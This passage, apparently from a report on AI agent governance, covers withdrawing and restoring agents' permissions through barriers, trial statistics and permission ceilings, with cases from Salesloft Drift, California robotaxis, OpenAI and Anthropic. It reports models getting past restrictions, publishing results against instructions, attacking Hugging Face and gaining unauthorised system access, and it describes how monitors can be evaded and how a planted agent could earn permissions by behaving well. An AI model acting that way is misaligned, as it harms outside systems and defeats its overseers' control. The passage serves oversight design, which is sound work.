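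Zhu and Wang propose recording which authority each job actually uses. The invoices continue because they rely on billing's authority. The contractor's email relies on the maintenance agent's authority, so it stops unless billing has independent authority to send the same email. In that case, the system can move the job to billing's authority, but only for the remaining work and only after a new authorisation decision; relabelling the job is not enough. A job that needs permission from both departments must stop when either withdraws it.

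*VERA* has a similar rule for agents with more than one source of authority. Zhu and Wang extend the rule to account for jobs sent out before the withdrawal.

### What the 17 tests found

Zhu and Wang built a version of the procedure and ran it on 17 cases. All 17 produced the outcomes they had specified in advance.

| What happened in the test | Cases | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The worker acknowledged a cancellation, with no cut or barrier | 2 | The scheduled action took effect anyway |
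| A cut, but no barrier | 1 | The action took effect anyway; verdict "not stopped" |
| A cut and a barrier | 2 | The barrier rejected the action; verdict "stopped" |
| A restart, or a process with outdated information | 2 | The barrier still rejected the action; verdict "stopped" |
| Shared work moved to another valid source of authority | 1 | The work continued; verdict "stopped" for the old authority |
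| Two actions accepted before the barrier | 1 | Both had receipts; verdict "stopped" |
| An open job, or a message in transit | 2 | Verdict "not stopped" |
| A service with hidden state, or a missing barrier | 2 | Verdict "cannot tell" |
| Invalid attempts, such as using half of a joint authorisation | 4 | The system rejected them |

In each of the first three rows, the worker had already scheduled the same kind of action before the intervention, and only the barrier stopped it. A company that relies on cancellation messages, or that only stops issuing new permissions, should therefore expect some old jobs to finish.

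All the tests ran locally and used harmless records in place of real actions, with no outside mail or cloud services. They show that the program works as designed, but not that it would work with the services a company actually uses. Zhu and Wang also wrote a separate program to check the results. It confirmed all 17 and rejected 44 records they had deliberately falsified.

The mathematical proof is more general, but it depends on nine assumptions, including that the company's list covers every service the old authority can reach, that every action passes through a barrier, and that the services' reports are truthful. If the list omits a mail account that someone set up outside the official systems, the company could receive a certificate while the agent continues to send email.

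The proof also can't help with a service that offers no way to inspect, block or time out old work. Such a service looks the same from the outside whether or not it still has a job to run, so the only justified verdict is "cannot tell". A company that relies on ordinary commercial services would probably get this verdict often, but it would at least learn which service to disconnect or investigate. Even a verdict of "stopped" does not mean that earlier actions have been undone or that every process has ended.

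### Revoking the Drift agent's tokens

Withdrawals may be hardest when they affect many organisations at once. Many customers of Drift, Salesloft's AI chat agent for sales teams, had connected it to their accounts at Salesforce, which stores companies' customer records. Drift held OAuth tokens for those accounts.

An intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June 2025, then entered Drift's Amazon cloud systems and took the tokens, according to The Hacker News (2025). *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), written for Google, reports that the attacker used the tokens to export large amounts of customer data between 8 and 18 August. SC Media reported that more than 700 organisations were affected.

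On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every active access and refresh token that connected Drift to Salesforce, and Salesforce removed Drift from its app marketplace. Some customers presumably lost a connection that nobody had misused, but revoking every token was justified because one intruder had reached the place where Drift kept its customers' tokens. If the companies had revoked only the tokens that investigators had seen in use, the attacker could still have tried the others. Revoking the refresh tokens was also important because the attacker might otherwise have used them to get new access tokens.

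The scope was too narrow. Salesloft had indicated that customers who did not connect Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. On 28 August, investigators confirmed that the attacker had also taken tokens for Drift Email, which connected to Google's mail service. The attacker had used them on 9 August to read email in a very small number of accounts. Google revoked those tokens and disabled the connection. Larsen and colleagues then advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

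The email tokens therefore remained valid for eight days after the first revocation. The only misuse of them that Larsen and colleagues describe came before that revocation, so the delay may have done no harm. Still, this was a case for suspending access broadly and then narrowing the suspension, because there was little reason to think that only the Salesforce tokens were in danger until someone had shown that the intruder could not reach the others.

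Salesforce later disabled its connections to all of Salesloft's products, as Salesforce Ben's *Salesforce Disables All Integrations With Salesloft Drift* reported. Salesloft's status page, *Salesforce Integrations* (2025), did not mark the incident resolved until 29 October. The shutdown may have been broader than necessary, because the investigation found only limited reconnaissance in the systems that run Salesloft's main product. Salesforce probably could not have known that at the time.

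Revoking Drift's tokens also didn't disable other credentials in the stolen data. The attacker had searched the data for passwords and keys to cloud services. One victim, Cloudflare, found 104 of its own access tokens there and replaced them all, though it saw no suspicious use of them. Similarly, if the maintenance agent leaks a file, the company should search that file for credentials and replace any it finds, including those that never belonged to the agent.

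## Restoring permissions and rechecking them when the agent changes

A few weeks after the maintenance agent lost its permission to use outside email, its department wants the permission back. The engineers have made a repair and think the agent is now safe. The evidence they need depends on whether the company withdrew the permission for a category of failure or for a specific misuse.

Under the misuse trigger, the agent lost email access because it sent customer records to an outside address, so the company needs proof only that the agent no longer does this. Engineers can sometimes make the misuse impossible, for example by having the mail gateway build every outside email from a template that holds only a fault number and a status. They could then confirm the fix by inspecting the gateway and trying to send a few forbidden messages.

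Under the category trigger, the agent lost access to email because it disclosed data to someone who wasn't authorized to see it. It could do the same through a web page, a log or a helper, and no single repair prevents all of these disclosures. The company therefore needs evidence of how the agent handles data in general, which usually requires many trials.

### How many clean trials are enough

If an agent fails with probability p in each trial, the chance that it passes n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record:

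(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

A company that sees no failures in n trials can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* explains that medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that no patient in a trial has had. Showing a rate below 1 in 100 takes about 300 trials without a failure, and below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this arithmetic to AI safety tests and gives the second figure as 2,995.

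The earlier test for withdrawing a permission also shows which rate the company should aim for. Suppose the agent sends 20 outside emails a week, a leak costs $50,000 and email access is worth $1,000 a week. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, the expected harm is

20 × 0.001 × $50,000 = $1,000 a week,

which is exactly what the access is worth. The company should therefore want a rate below 1 in 1,000. It can't wait for 3,000 real emails, which would take almost three years, so it has to simulate most of them.

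Three thousand is also a minimum, because a trial counts as clean only if someone would have noticed a failure. If the check that scores the trials catches a share d of failures, the bound becomes 3/(n × d). At the 70.3% miss rate that Ji and colleagues found for changes that Claude Code's classifier reviewed, the company would need about 10,000 trials.

The trials must also be independent. If engineers write 120 scenarios and produce 25 variations of each, the agent will tend to pass or fail a whole family together. Kaur gives a standard correction, which divides the number of trials by

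1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the number of variations per scenario and ρ is the correlation between them. With a modest correlation of 0.1, the 3,000 trials are worth only about 880.

Finally, the company should set the number of trials before testing begins, because extending the test after a failure makes it easier to pass. Suppose one trial fails by chance and the company extends the test to about 4,740 trials, the number at which a single failure still gives a bound of 1 in 1,000. An agent whose true failure rate is 1 in 1,000 would then have two chances to pass, and its probability of passing would rise from 5% to about 7.6%. If engineers repair the agent after a failure, they should restart the count from zero.

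Engineers can check the trials by running them on the old, unrepaired agent. If it also passes, the trials can't distinguish a repaired agent from a broken one. Kaur calls this comparison a positive control and notes that AI laboratories rarely report one. A test that broken agents usually fail and repaired ones usually pass also needs far fewer runs. In one of Kaur's illustrations, ordinary prompts produce a harm once in 1,000 tries with an unsafe model and half as often with an acceptable one. Another procedure produces the harm 90% of the time with the unsafe model and 10% of the time with the acceptable one. A single clean run of that procedure provides as much evidence as about 4,400 ordinary prompts without the harm. If the engineers can reliably reproduce the original leak in the old agent, a few clean runs of the new one are good evidence that they fixed that fault.

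### Why replaying the incident says little about the category

Suppose the agent passes 3,000 variations of the original task, in which it traces a fault and emails someone about it. The company has learnt a lot about that kind of email, but almost nothing about whether the agent will use a real customer's record as an example on a public help page, because no trial gave it the chance. Kaur makes the general point that, without an assumption linking the test cases to real use, a perfect test result places no upper limit on the rate of harm in real use.

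The company could instead draw its trials from the whole range of the agent's work. If the mix matches real use and the check covers every route, 3,000 clean trials would show that the total rate of disclosure is below about 1 in 1,000. But if the trials were spread evenly over six routes, each route would get 500, enough to show only that its own rate is below about 1 in 167. This weaker limit matters if a rare route is also the most harmful.

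Checking every route is difficult. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) tested agents on tasks involving private data in healthcare, finance, law and business. When several agents worked together, 27.2% of final outputs and 68.8% of messages between agents contained data that the task didn't require. In about 42% of runs, a check of the final output alone would have found nothing even though data had leaked elsewhere. The models tested are now old, and many of these leaks stayed inside the system, so the percentages may not apply to the maintenance agent. But that agent has a helper, and a test that examined only outside email would miss what the two send each other.

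A category can also contain failures that nobody has thought of. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for estimating the chance that an agent's next session will contain a kind of failure that testers haven't yet seen. Testers can check the result after every session and stop when it is low enough, which would make an ordinary test unreliable. In a trial on real coding-agent sessions, with failures sorted into 538 kinds, it took an average of 3,045 sessions to show with 95% confidence that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%.

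Roughly the same number of trials can therefore show either that one known failure happens less than 0.1% of the time or that unknown kinds of failure appear in less than 10% of sessions. The comparison is a little unfair, because the 538 kinds cover everything that can go wrong in coding, and data disclosures alone would include fewer. Still, it suggests that restoring permissions will take much longer when a company withdraws them for a category of failure than for a specific misuse.

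Human review adds work. In one version of their method, Li and colleagues used automated labels and checked the true label for only some sessions. This reduced the number of true labels from 3,045 to 896, but the testers had to run 8,943 sessions.

### Four ways to end a withdrawal

The company can let a withdrawal expire, end it when evidence supports doing so, return the permission in stages, or make the loss permanent.

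| Method | When it suits | Main danger | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic expiry | Minor failures and probable false alarms | The fault may still be there | Whoever writes the condition, in advance |
| Restoration on evidence | Faults that engineers can reproduce and repair | The tests may not resemble the work | An engineer outside the department that uses the agent |
| Staged return | Failures too rare for tests to rule out | Reviewers may approve each stage out of habit | The same engineer, within limits the company sets |
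| Permanent loss | Permissions worth less than the evidence would cost | The ban may outlast its reason | A senior manager |

In none of these cases should the agent decide, and the department that wants it back should supply evidence but not judge it.

Expiry dates work better for permissions than for bans. If a permission expires too early, the agent stops working and someone complains, but nobody may notice that a ban has expired too early until the next leak. The company should therefore put an expiry date on any permission it restores, and let a ban on outside email expire automatically only if the ban followed a minor mistake, such as sending an outdated price list.

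An agent may lose a permission permanently because the testing needed to restore it would cost more than the permission is worth. Suppose an engineer who costs $60 an hour spends five minutes reviewing each trial. Reviewing 3,000 trials would cost $15,000, and if email access is worth $1,000 a week, the company would recover that in 15 weeks. But if a leak would be so harmful that the company had to show a rate below 1 in 100,000, it would need 300,000 trials, which would cost $1.5 million to review. The company would do better to have an employee send the emails.

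Staged return relies on the fact that a small exposure takes less evidence to justify. After 3,000 clean trials, the agent's leak rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. At that rate, an agent sending 20 emails a week would have a 2% chance of a leak in the next week but about a 65% chance over a year. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes similar reasoning for aircraft. A thousand or so test flights can't show that a type of aircraft will fly safely for its whole life, which may include over 100 million flights. They may justify flying a small fleet for six months, and if nothing fails, those months help justify flying a larger fleet for the next six. Researchers who assess driverless cars call this confidence bootstrapping, according to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026).

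For the maintenance agent, the company could start by having it draft emails to outsiders for an engineer to read and send. After eight clean weeks, the agent could email a short list of suppliers itself, and later anyone outside the company. Eight weeks produce only 160 emails, enough on their own to show only that the leak rate is below about 1 in 53. The first stage is useful mainly because the engineer can stop a bad email and may see mistakes that the simulated trials missed.

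The company should also restore only the permissions it means to. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) examined agents that store a user's approval as a lasting rule. In one case, the software stored a rule for only the main part of an approved command, such as "chmod", which changes who may use a file. If the company switches such an agent back on, old approvals may return with it. The company should delete them or recheck them at each use, as in commit-time authorization. In local tests reported in *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026), such rechecking rejected all 112 operations whose authority was out of date and allowed legitimate work to resume in all 32 cases.

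### A fixed ceiling for an agent that changes

The discussion so far has assumed that the agent stays the same between the test and the return of its permission. But many agents save new memories, acquire tools, create helpers and move to new models, often while an old permission is still in force. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) proposes a way to decide whether that permission should remain in force.

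In their model, a grant has three parts. The first is a ceiling, B, which lists every effect the agent may ever have under that grant, such as updating a particular branch of the code. The second is a smaller set of permissions active at the start. The third, the transition envelope, lists the kinds of change after which the grant may remain in force.

The agent can give up active permissions at any time. To gain one, it must meet a condition on evidence that the grant specifies. Exchanging one permission for another, such as database access for deployment, also counts as a gain. In every case, a monitor outside the agent applies the formula

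Pₜ = Pₜᵖʳᵒᵖ ∩ B.

Here Pₜᵖʳᵒᵖ is the proposed set of permissions at time t, and Pₜ is the set that becomes active. The symbol ∩ selects only the permissions that are in both the proposal and the ceiling. Suppose the company issues a new grant after the leak. Its ceiling includes reading code, writing to the working branch, deploying and emailing colleagues, but only the first two are active. The agent later passes its deployment tests, and the system proposes adding deployment and outside email. Only deployment becomes active, because the ceiling does not include outside email and only a new grant from the company can change that.

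The list of changes limits which agent may use the permissions, separately from the ceiling on what the agent can do. If the agent changes in a way that isn't on the list, the monitor suspends the entire grant before the next protected action, even if every active permission is still below the ceiling.

### What the theorem guarantees

Zhang and Zhang prove that changes in the agent can't take its effects beyond the ceilings its user has issued. The proof needs four assumptions:

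- Every protected effect passes through the monitor.
- The monitor's description of each request covers everything the action will actually do.
- All active permissions, including those of helpers, lie within a ceiling that the user issued.
- The agent can't alter the monitor.

The proof is then a chain. If Eff is what an action actually does and Req is what the monitor thinks it will do, then

Eff ⊆ Req ⊆ Pₜ ⊆ B,

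where ⊆ means "is contained in".

The second assumption is probably the hardest to meet. In an example from the paper, an agent has permission to run tests but not to use the network. Its software then loads a network tool without notifying the monitor, and the tests start sending their output to an outside server. The monitor receives only a request to run tests and approves it every time, because it is applying its rules correctly to outdated information about the agent.

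Even if all four assumptions hold, the theorem covers only individual effects, not how information moves between them. If the ceiling includes both querying the customer database and emailing suppliers, the agent can send customer records to a supplier without exceeding it. The model would therefore not have prevented the original leak, and the company would still need a rule against dangerous combinations.

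Zhang and Zhang have not yet measured how well the model works. They also give no general method for choosing the ceiling, which protects little if it is too high and interrupts useful work if it is too low.

### Six classes of change

Zhang and Zhang distinguish six classes of change that may make a grant out of date. The examples in the table are for the maintenance agent.

| Class | Example | Typical response |
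|---|---|---|
| Control state | The company moves the agent to a new model | Test the agent again, and continue only if the grant allows this kind of change |
| Capability | The agent gains a tool that can use the internet | Work out again what it can do, then reduce its permissions or ask for a new grant |
| Delegation | It creates a helper | Give the helper only what its part of the task needs |
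| Task or phase | It moves from testing a repair to deploying it | Require a separate check before the new phase |
| Trust context | It saves text from a bug report as a lasting instruction | Record where the text came from, and review it before any serious action |
| Enforcement | Someone switches off the mail gateway's logs | Stop until someone outside the agent's control approves the change |

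The classes overlap. An instruction saved from a bug report, for instance, changes both the trust context and the control state.

A change of phase is the easiest to overlook, because the agent, its model and its tools stay the same. Monitoring only the list of tools would miss it. Suspending the grant whenever any part of the agent changed would miss very little, but it would also stop the agent whenever it saved a harmless note. As a compromise, *Authorization Closure Graph* (2026) suggests that when a user changes only some instructions, the system should cancel the permissions that depended on those instructions, keep the others, and ask only for the missing approval.

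### Why the agent's own evidence can't raise the ceiling

Many companies expand an agent's autonomy as it builds up a good record. Zhang and Zhang accept this below the ceiling but not above it, because the agent often produces the record itself by running the tests, writing the logs and completing the tasks that count as successes. An attacker who controls the agent through planted instructions can make it behave well until it earns the permission the attacker wants. The real limit on such an agent is therefore the highest level of permission it can earn through good behaviour, whatever its current level.

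Good behaviour can also show that an agent is competent without showing that it will resist manipulation. An agent that addresses 1,000 emails correctly might still follow a malicious instruction in the next document it reads.

Weak evidence does less damage when an agent's permissions have a fixed ceiling. If the agent's record is misleading, the worst result is that every permission up to the ceiling becomes active, and the company accepted that possibility when it issued the grant. The same applies to trust scores like AgentCap's, which rise with each normal outcome.

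If the company wants a firm limit below the ceiling, it must require something the agent can't produce, such as an engineer's signature or a test by an independent evaluator. The 3,000 email trials would qualify only if someone else ran and scored them. Even then, as Kaur notes, a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would at work.

Evidence also tends to accumulate, so an agent's active permissions may rise to the firm limit and stay there. Zhang and Zhang suggest removing any permission the agent hasn't used for a while. This reduces the damage from ordinary mistakes but doesn't lower the limit, because the agent can earn the permission again the same way.

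### When a new model replaces the old one

Suppose the company has restored outside email after 3,000 clean trials, and the model's developer releases a new version. *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (2026) found that leaks through agents' tools varied with the model's provider and with the route, so the old version's clean results may not apply to the new one. Unless the grant lists this kind of change as allowed, the permission should lapse until someone has tested the new version.

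Evidence gathered before the change may still count. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) calculates how much it counts for a driverless car, using cautious assumptions. Version A has driven 69 million miles without a fatality. That record and strong prior confidence in the car's design are enough to claim, with 95% confidence, that version A is at least as safe as a human driver. How far the changed version, B, must drive to support the same claim depends on how sure the assessors are that it is no worse than A.

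| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Miles B must drive without a fatality |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

At 80%, B needs more miles than A did, because the assessors began with strong confidence in A's design and have this weaker belief about B. The maintenance agent's numbers would be far smaller, but the company has the same problem. If it can't explain why the new model should be at least as careful as the old one, it should plan to repeat most of the trials. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) reports that, when a car moves to a new setting, evidence from the old setting helps only to a limited extent.

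The company also has to know when the model has changed, and providers don't always make this visible. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) cites research that found that ChatGPT's behaviour differed substantially between versions only months apart. The paper recommends that any claim about reliability include the version tested and the changes that require a new assessment, including changes to instructions, filters and the sources a model searches. Between full assessments, the company could run a small set of standard tasks every day and investigate if the results shift.

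A new model can also undermine the reason for a ban, although Zhang and Zhang discuss only grants. If the company banned the agent from outside email because its model followed planted instructions, the leak is evidence about that model, but much weaker evidence about a replacement with different training. If the company kept the ban forever, it would lose $1,000 of useful work a week over a fault the new model may not have.

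The ban should still stay in force until the company has tested the replacement. Otherwise a department could escape any ban by changing the version number. Even if the evidence against the old model no longer applies, the company has no evidence in favour of the new one, so the new model should start with as few permissions as any other untested agent. Engineers can use the record of the old failure to decide what to test first. They can replay the leak in an afternoon, and if the new model makes the same mistake, they needn't run the other trials. If the cause was a wrong entry in the address book, changing the model doesn't fix it, and the ban should remain until someone corrects the entry.

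## How driverless-car permits and laboratory agents have been restricted

The maintenance agent is invented, but organisations have made the same decisions about real systems. California's regulators have withdrawn permits from two driverless-car companies. In 2026 the AI laboratories OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their own agents and later let most of them resume.

### Pony.ai and Cruise

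A company in California needs one permit to test driverless cars with a safety driver on board, another to test them without one, and a third to run a commercial service. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues all three, so it can withdraw one and leave the others. But under rules that took effect in April 2018, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a whole permit. A company might later have a suspended permit reinstated, but revocation ended the permit.

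The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a hearing, lists only two companies that the DMV acted against. In October 2021, a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign less than 2.5 seconds after its driving software shut down. The federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, found that a diagnostic check could treat a harmless rounding error as a sign that the car had lost track of its location, and switch the system off. Pony.ai corrected the code immediately, and NHTSA accepted the repair and let the three affected cars return to the road.

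The DMV withdrew Pony.ai's permit soon after the crash. By late 2022 the DMV had allowed the company to drive again with a safety driver. It then suspended the company a second time, over its test drivers, and lifted that suspension at the end of the year. Pony.ai has since moved its operations out of California. The Assembly gives a second-hand account that is not entirely consistent, calling the first withdrawal a revocation but writing that the DMV later suspended the company "again".

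The DMV withdrew Pony.ai's permit for much longer than the repair took. The withdrawal was easy to justify at first, because nobody yet knew why the software had shut down. The case for withdrawing the whole permit weakened once engineers found a coding error that affected three cars. The DMV may still have wondered what else Pony.ai's testing had missed, and requiring a safety driver was a reasonable way to find out.

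Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had a much larger operation. In August 2023 another state agency allowed it to run robotaxis commercially at all hours. Within days, Cruise cars had blocked emergency crews, stalled at junctions and collided with a fire engine. The DMV could have suspended Cruise's permits but instead persuaded the company to halve its fleet.

Halving a fleet reduces the number of cars on the road without changing what each one is permitted to do. If every car is equally likely to block a fire engine, half as many cars should cause roughly half as many blockages. But a software flaw is just as dangerous in each car that stays on the road.

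On 2 October 2023 a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car. The car stopped, then moved again and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. On 24 October the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for commercial service and for driverless testing. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gives four legal grounds: the cars were not safe for public operation, Cruise had misrepresented safety information, there was an unreasonable risk to the public, and Cruise was engaged in a practice that called for immediate suspension. All four are categories of failure, and none describes a particular act such as moving off after a collision.

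The misrepresentation charge concerned a video. According to the Assembly's paper, Cruise allegedly paused it before the part in which the car dragged the pedestrian. *Cruise Shuts Down Self Driving Cars Due to California Safety Concerns* reports that Cruise disputed this and maintained that it had shared the material promptly. Because the DMV depends heavily on what companies tell it, a misleading account casts doubt on all the evidence behind the permits, while a collision is evidence about how the cars behave in one kind of situation. A broad withdrawal is therefore easier to defend when a company has misled the DMV.

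Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver during the suspension, and the DMV told the company what it had to do to reapply for the other two. KQED's *California DMV Pumps the Brakes on Cruise Driverless Taxis in San Francisco* described the suspension as indefinite.

The Assembly's paper uses "revoked" for the DMV's decision in one place and "suspended" in another, but the DMV's statement calls it a suspension. The difference hardly mattered, because Cruise stopped its robotaxis across the United States and never regained its driverless permits. General Motors later stopped funding Cruise, and in February 2025 it became clear that the service would not return. But it was General Motors that decided to close Cruise, and the collision, the publicity and the expense of the business may have influenced that decision as much as the DMV did.

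### What two cases can support

The Assembly's paper concludes that the DMV used its powers sparingly, as Ayres and Braithwaite's warning about all-or-nothing penalties would predict. The best evidence comes from August 2023, when the DMV had serious concerns about Cruise but chose a voluntary arrangement that its rules did not provide for. Cruise could presumably have refused, although the threat of suspension gave it good reason to agree.

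During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, cars belonging to Waymo, the largest operator, stopped for two minutes or more on 1,593 occasions. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to have cars moved, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. The Assembly does not list Waymo among the companies that have faced action. Suspending its permit would have ended more than a million passenger trips a month, so leaving the permit in place may well have been the better option, but it meant that the DMV imposed no penalty.

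The DMV acted quickly after a single Pony.ai crash, which is evidence against a general reluctance to act. It may have found a small test fleet easier to stop than a commercial service, or it may have considered the crash more serious than stalled cars. Two companies are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

The cases also don't show that milder penalties would have prevented the injury in October. Cruise had already agreed to cut its fleet, which was something like a milder penalty, and the collision happened anyway. That doesn't show that the cut failed, since nobody knows what would have happened with the full fleet. The DMV also had poor information. It learned of many stalled cars only from social media and the news, so it may have held back partly because it never heard about other failures.

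### The rules of April 2026

On 28 April 2026 the California DMV adopted rules that let it restrict part of a driverless-car company's operation. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) mentions limits on fleet size, location, speed and weather. The Assembly's paper adds limits on hours and a requirement to put a safety driver or support staff in the car. The invented examples in the table show how these restrictions suit different failures.

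| Restriction | A failure it would suit | What it would leave in place |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer cars in an area | Stalled cars that block a busy district | The same fault in each remaining car |
| A smaller area or fewer types of road | Errors at tram crossings | Errors that could happen on any street |
| Shorter hours | Trouble recognising people in the dark | Trouble in tunnels during the day |
| Speed or weather limits | Late braking in heavy rain | Late braking on a dry road |
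| A safety driver on board | A fault nobody has yet explained | Failures the driver doesn't notice in time |

The DMV can therefore impose a modest consequence on very broad grounds. The rules list specific events, such as failing to answer a request for information, but they also cover any other good cause to find an unreasonable risk of injury.

To have a restriction lifted, a company submits data showing how it has addressed the problems that led to it. The Assembly's summary gives no deadline for the DMV's answer and no standard of proof. A restriction could therefore last as long as a suspension, although the company could keep operating and collect evidence in the meantime.

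Police officers can also report a car that breaks a traffic law by issuing a "notice of noncompliance" to the manufacturer, which must pass it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer saw a clear danger of injury. The Assembly's paper points out that the notices have no fixed penalty and that the police need not send the DMV a copy, so the department may depend on the company to report itself. KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets* reports the DMV's explanation that repeated or severe violations can lead to gradually stronger action, up to suspension or revocation. KTVU gives 1 July 2026 as the start of the new system, while the Assembly's paper gives 1 January.

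Local emergency officials can also order driverless cars out of an area. The company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes, and violations may lead to restrictions or a suspension. This rule is close to a misuse trigger because it clearly defines the violation and allows a choice of consequences.

Companies must now report stalled cars and system failures as well as crashes. Those still testing must also report hard braking. The rules define this as deceleration of more than 5 metres per second squared that lasts at least half a second and slows the car by at least 3 metres per second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more. The measure is objective, but it would include necessary braking, such as for a child, as well as mistaken braking, such as for a shadow, so it is better suited to starting an investigation than to triggering a restriction automatically.

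The rules also require companies to obtain driverless permits in stages. A company with ordinary cars must complete 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver before it tests without one, and another 50,000 before it applies to run a commercial service. By the 3/n rule, 50,000 miles without a given failure show only that it happens less than about once in 17,000 miles. That would be useful evidence about stalled cars but almost none about serious injuries. Companies have reported only seven serious-injury crashes and two deaths across the United States since 2021, over many millions of miles. The DMV will therefore still be learning about the most serious failures after it grants the last permit, which makes the ability to impose partial restrictions more valuable.

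### OpenAI's long-running model

An AI laboratory that stops its own agent is both the agent's owner and its regulator. It also has to restrict agents before releasing them, because models act during training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens the behavior that earned high scores. These tasks often involve running code and using other tools, so models need permissions during training, as finished agents do.

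OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes how the company withdrew an agent that could work alone for very long periods. The model behind it had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. During limited use inside the company, the model sometimes tried to get past restrictions where earlier models had given up. In one case it published results on a public website, although its instructions allowed it to use only an internal channel.

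OpenAI paused all internal use of the model, across every task and every copy, after a series of incidents that its tests had not anticipated. OpenAI gives no dates for the pause, but it had restored limited access several weeks before the July announcement.

Before doing so, OpenAI trained the model to remember its instructions better over long tasks. It also built a monitor that reviews each session as a whole, because a series of individually acceptable actions can lead to a result nobody would have approved. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the work should continue. Anthropic's experiments suggest that this human check is a weak safeguard if the alerts are frequent.

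OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low-severity. One miss was a command that would have stopped every program the model had permission to stop on that machine, but it timed out. It might have looked much more serious if it had run. OpenAI reports no serious evasion of the safeguards since it restored access.

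### OpenAI's pauses after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a security evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's response was much broader than the one for its long-running model. OpenAI immediately stopped its frontier models in research clusters from doing any work that involved running code or using tools with possible internet access, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

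OpenAI then narrowed the restriction. It soon restored a limited, more secure way of running code, and it reviewed each remaining type of work individually. Some resumed under the new controls, and some had to wait for stronger isolation. OpenAI gave priority to safety research, which is sensible because that research could help establish when the rest might resume.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. When it announced this on 18 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold. Besides the attack, these measures responded to OpenAI's determination on 7 August that Astra, an upcoming model, might have critical cyber-security capabilities. A capability threshold restricts a model for what it could do, whether or not it has done anything wrong. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports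 the company as saying that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face attack specifically, although the attack had made them more urgent.

The August announcement includes a rule that is close to a written revocation condition. If monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. They should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This places the burden of proof on those who want the work to continue. The rule doesn't specify how the work may restart.

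OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it monitors. Customers lost very little. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* reports that product work, most deployment and most research continued. It also quotes Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, noting that a laboratory that slows down alone worsens its competitive position. A laboratory therefore has a reason to end its pause early, just as the department that uses the maintenance agent has a reason to want the agent back.

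### Anthropic's halt to evaluations and training environments

Anthropic stopped some kinds of work. On 30 July it disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security evaluations. The models were running without their usual safeguards so that testers could measure what they could do. An outside company had built the test environments, which should have had no internet connection but did.

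Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, reports that the company paused all external security evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, its internal ones. It also paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, but its released models stayed available. Earlier in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic had said that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. It was therefore willing to restrict the dangerous settings but not the models in general.

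The right breadth for that restriction depends on the cause. If the only problem was a misconfigured connection, Anthropic could have repaired one company's environments and let other testers continue. But the UK AI Security Institute reported unauthorised actions by one of the same models, Claude Mythos 5, in a test where the institute had deliberately provided internet access. A configuration error can't explain that case, so there was good reason to suspect a problem in the model.

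In a later assessment that supports this suspicion, Anthropic found that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that they were acting on real systems, and had been willing to cause harm to finish a task. In a simulated version of one exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The flaw was in the models, but it mattered most when they were asked to carry out attacks. Anthropic still thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, and believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents.

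By 31 August internal and external evaluations had resumed. Outside testers working with unreleased models now had to isolate their environments from the internet by default, verify the isolation before each evaluation, tell the model exactly what was off limits, and monitor it continuously. Most reinforcement learning had also resumed, with a classifier that blocks suspicious actions. Some high-risk environments stayed closed until someone could review them or Anthropic could install a newer classifier.

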